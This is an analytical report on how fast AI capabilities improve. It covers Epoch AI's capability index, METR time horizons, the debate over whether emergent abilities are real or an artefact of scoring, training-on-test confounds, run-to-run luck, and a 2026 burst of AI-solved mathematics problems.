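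Anthropic's progress may have sped up at the end of 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its best score rose by 23 points a year. Some of that increase came from adding the Fable models alongside the Opus ones. Within the Opus line, the score rose by 17.5 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in July. Both figures cover less than nine months and start from a date chosen after looking at the scores, so they are much weaker evidence than OpenAI's leap in 2024.

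Separate evidence points to faster research at Anthropic. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

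### What METR's time horizons add

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure other than the ECI that covers the same years. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, compared with more than nine months at the old rate of 6.4 points a year. Epoch AI's joined-line analysis also found a 40% speed-up in the time horizons in October 2024, which was smaller and later than the break in the ECI.

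The time horizon's scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human working time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

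This affects the 2024 break in two ways. METR estimated time horizons of 9 minutes for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 39 minutes for o1, released a month later. Most of that increase lies in the easy stretch, so it probably overstates the jump in ability. But the later speed-up may be larger than it looks. The best models crossed the easy stretch mostly before the break that Epoch AI found, when their horizons could grow quickly without much gain in ability. Since then, each doubling has required success on tasks that really do get harder.

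Individual time horizons can also show apparent jumps that don't appear on the ECI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half that in February, less than three months after Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, that is nearly three months ahead of trend. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155, which was 2 points below the reasoning line and not a record.

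METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

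These results support Epoch AI's warning that its measures favour work a computer can check. They don't show whether judgement is improving more slowly, because a low score today is compatible with any rate of progress. To find a jump or speed-up in judgement, METR would need to give the same tasks to a series of older and newer models.

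## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Emergent abilities show up on plots of scores against training compute rather than release dates, so how suddenly they appear over time depends on how quickly developers scale up. Suppose a score rises from near zero to near its ceiling when training compute increases tenfold. If the largest models use four times as much compute each year, the rise takes about 20 months. If a developer increases compute tenfold between one model and the next, the whole rise happens in a single release.

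*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard definition of an emergent ability, one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and collected dozens of cases from earlier work. One case tested models on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 scores stayed close to zero as training compute increased many times over, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task.

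Another case was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was the cause and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, then beat chance without that redesign. Anyone extrapolating from the GPT-3 results would have predicted failure. This abrupt change took about two years, though, from GPT-3 in 2020 to PaLM in 2022.

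### The argument that the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these leaps come from how researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from the fact that language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As models grow, the chance that each token is right improves smoothly. Many benchmarks, however, give a mark only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then:

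Chance of an exact match = (chance that each token is right)^(number of tokens)

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact matches | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten and look completely incapable.

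Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the argument only requires the formula to be roughly right. It depends more on per-token accuracy improving smoothly on the task in question. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, support this for text in general but don't guarantee it for every task.

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the share of exact matches rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. These results are good evidence that the small models had some ability, but weaker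 evidence that improvement is smooth, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest and the test could easily have missed a bend in the curve between them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any emergence. In another researcher's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, two rules accounted for over 92% of the cases. One was exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most probable. That share would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules caused the jumps if most BIG-bench tasks used those two rules anyway. As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump. They used the Brier score, which measures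 the squared error in a model's probabilities and so gives credit for near misses, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. As one network grew, its accuracy at classifying handwritten characters improved steadily, but its score rose abruptly when it got credit only for classifying three characters correctly. Another network, which compressed and reconstructed photographs, seemed to gain that ability suddenly when the score counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed threshold. These experiments show that strict scoring can make smooth progress look like a leap, but not that it produced every published leap. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

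### When only a complete answer is useful

Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice, because a payment with nine of the ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong person. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability that leaps under a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily under a finer one should still count as emergent. The finer score is the better guide to whether something inside the model changed abruptly, but the pass-or-fail score may be the better guide to when people will be able to rely on the model.

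A smooth measure gives early warning of a jump only if someone knows what value the model must reach. To get 90% of ten-token answers completely right, a model needs about 99% accuracy per token, and for hundred-token answers it needs about 99.9%. This calculation can forecast arithmetic scores fairly well. It helps much less with tasks like finding a security flaw, where nobody knows how many steps must go right or which mistakes the model could correct.

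Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-bench tasks, that the probability small models gave to correct answers was rising while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models change abruptly inside than against the claim that useful abilities can appear unexpectedly.

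### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

Some thresholds remain even when near misses earn credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They plotted scores against training loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as models get larger or train for longer. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

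For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. This probability also started to rise only near the threshold, which contradicts the premise that performance on each task improves smoothly. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without a model getting better at the task. They did not repeat this check on the mathematics problems, which they scored by exact match.

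Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curves bend rather than jump. The bend came at nearly the same loss for models of different sizes. A small model could cross the threshold if it trained for long enough, so these abilities weren't exclusive to large models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to recall and continue sequences they had seen earlier, with each ability appearing at about the same loss regardless of model size, except for one ability in the smallest model. These results help with forecasting once one model has crossed a threshold, but they can't be used to predict the threshold for a new task.

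Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a certain number of layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. This is a clear counterexample to the view that all emergence comes from scoring. However, the task is artificial, and the result does not show how many of the published jumps had such a cause.

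### How practice moves the threshold

Models also differ in how much training they have had on a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They gave models trained before November 2023 the same extra training on questions from other multiple-choice tests. At several stages they estimated the emergence point, the training compute at which scores first rise above chance. They also measured how well a straight line fitted the scores when compute was plotted on a logarithmic scale, with 1 being a perfect fit.

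| Practice questions | Emergence point (operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Practice lowered the emergence point by a factor of 23 and removed most of the bend. Much of what seemed to emerge was probably skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Scores rose more smoothly when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. Smoother scoring does not always remove the bend, since switching to the Brier score worked for LaMDA on BIG-bench but not on MMLU.

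*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses extra training on a task to forecast how capable a model must be before the ability appears without that training. The extra training makes the ability appear in weaker models, and how far this threshold moves as the amount of training changes helps estimate where it would be with none. On one grammar test, even the weakest model in the study showed the ability after training on the full dataset.

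Practice on test-like tasks can also make scores jump over time. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older models with the same training compute, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both gaps almost vanished when the older and newer models had equal practice. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score sharply by adding exam-style material to its training data, without a larger model, and much of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

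### Luck in a single training run

Most plots of scores against scale show one training run at each size, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated runs hundreds of times on small models, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

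With only one run per model size, an ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the odds of success have changed little. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next size up, there is a 36% chance that a single run at each size will fail at the smaller and succeed at the larger. There is also a 16% chance of the opposite result, which would look like the larger model had lost the ability.

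The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring was not the cause. They also found a minimum size for success (no run with fewer than three layers succeeded, for instance), but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Plotting single runs would probably have made the threshold look too high.

To test a more realistic model, researchers erased part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A version with three times as many parameters scored about 25% in every run. This shows that luck can affect an ordinary language model's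 score, mostly through whether the model learns the answer format. Nobody has repeated a full-scale training run often enough to know how much luck affects the scores of frontier models.

### Why averages look smoother than single tasks

David Owen of Epoch AI measured how much these irregularities affect forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used results from smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times more training compute. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-bench tasks the average error was 18 points, though the predictions were still much better than chance.

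Averages are easier to predict because tasks rarely improve sharply at the same scale. If a benchmark contains 20 equally weighted tasks and one of them jumps by 60 points, the overall score rises by only 3. Several such jumps at different scales add up to a fairly steady rise. Epoch AI's combined index averages over even more tasks, so it can rise smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. For predicting one dangerous ability, the 18-point error is more relevant than the 6-point one.

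Averaging over training runs also makes progress look smoother. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy rose more smoothly with model size than accuracy in the typical run did. Both kinds of average are valid, but they can hide jumps in the one model a developer releases or on the particular tasks a user cares about.

### Open problems in mathematics as a test case

The clearest recent burst of new results came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI proofs. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

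This passes even AI Impacts' ten-year test for a jump. The old rate was fewer than 32 resolutions in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the six-month total would have taken more than 34 years. A separate estimate in AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a similar baseline. It found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, which implies that about one in 100 open conjectures should be resolved every year and a half. Whether the burst is a jump or the start of a lasting speed-up depends on what happens to the remaining problems, though the list is fixed and must eventually run out.

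The count is much weaker evidence about thresholds in scale. It is plotted against time, and more than model size changed during those six months. Developers also started to attempt problems in bulk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published 372 results on one day in October. About 63% of these were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted, and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Earlier models might have solved some of the same problems if anyone had tried them on all 4,000.

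Publication dates can also bunch results together. A website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. This is unlikely to explain much of djbinder's count, because mathematicians would have noticed a forgotten solution to one of the 100 most-discussed problems.

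Steady improvement could also produce a sudden burst of solutions here. A proof counts only when it is complete, much as exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The famous problems on the list are still open because mathematicians have failed to solve them, so almost none are easy for mathematicians. A model may therefore solve none of the 100 until it becomes slightly stronger than the best mathematicians, and may then solve many within months.

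The results fit a general ability that reached the level needed to solve many problems at about the same time, and don't look like the product of one new trick. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's batch the share was also about a fifth, and the problems came from most broad areas of mathematics. To find out whether the ability rose abruptly, researchers could test a series of older and newer models on the same problems with the same computing time, and give credit for partial results such as special cases. To isolate the effect of scale, they would need models that differ only in training compute.
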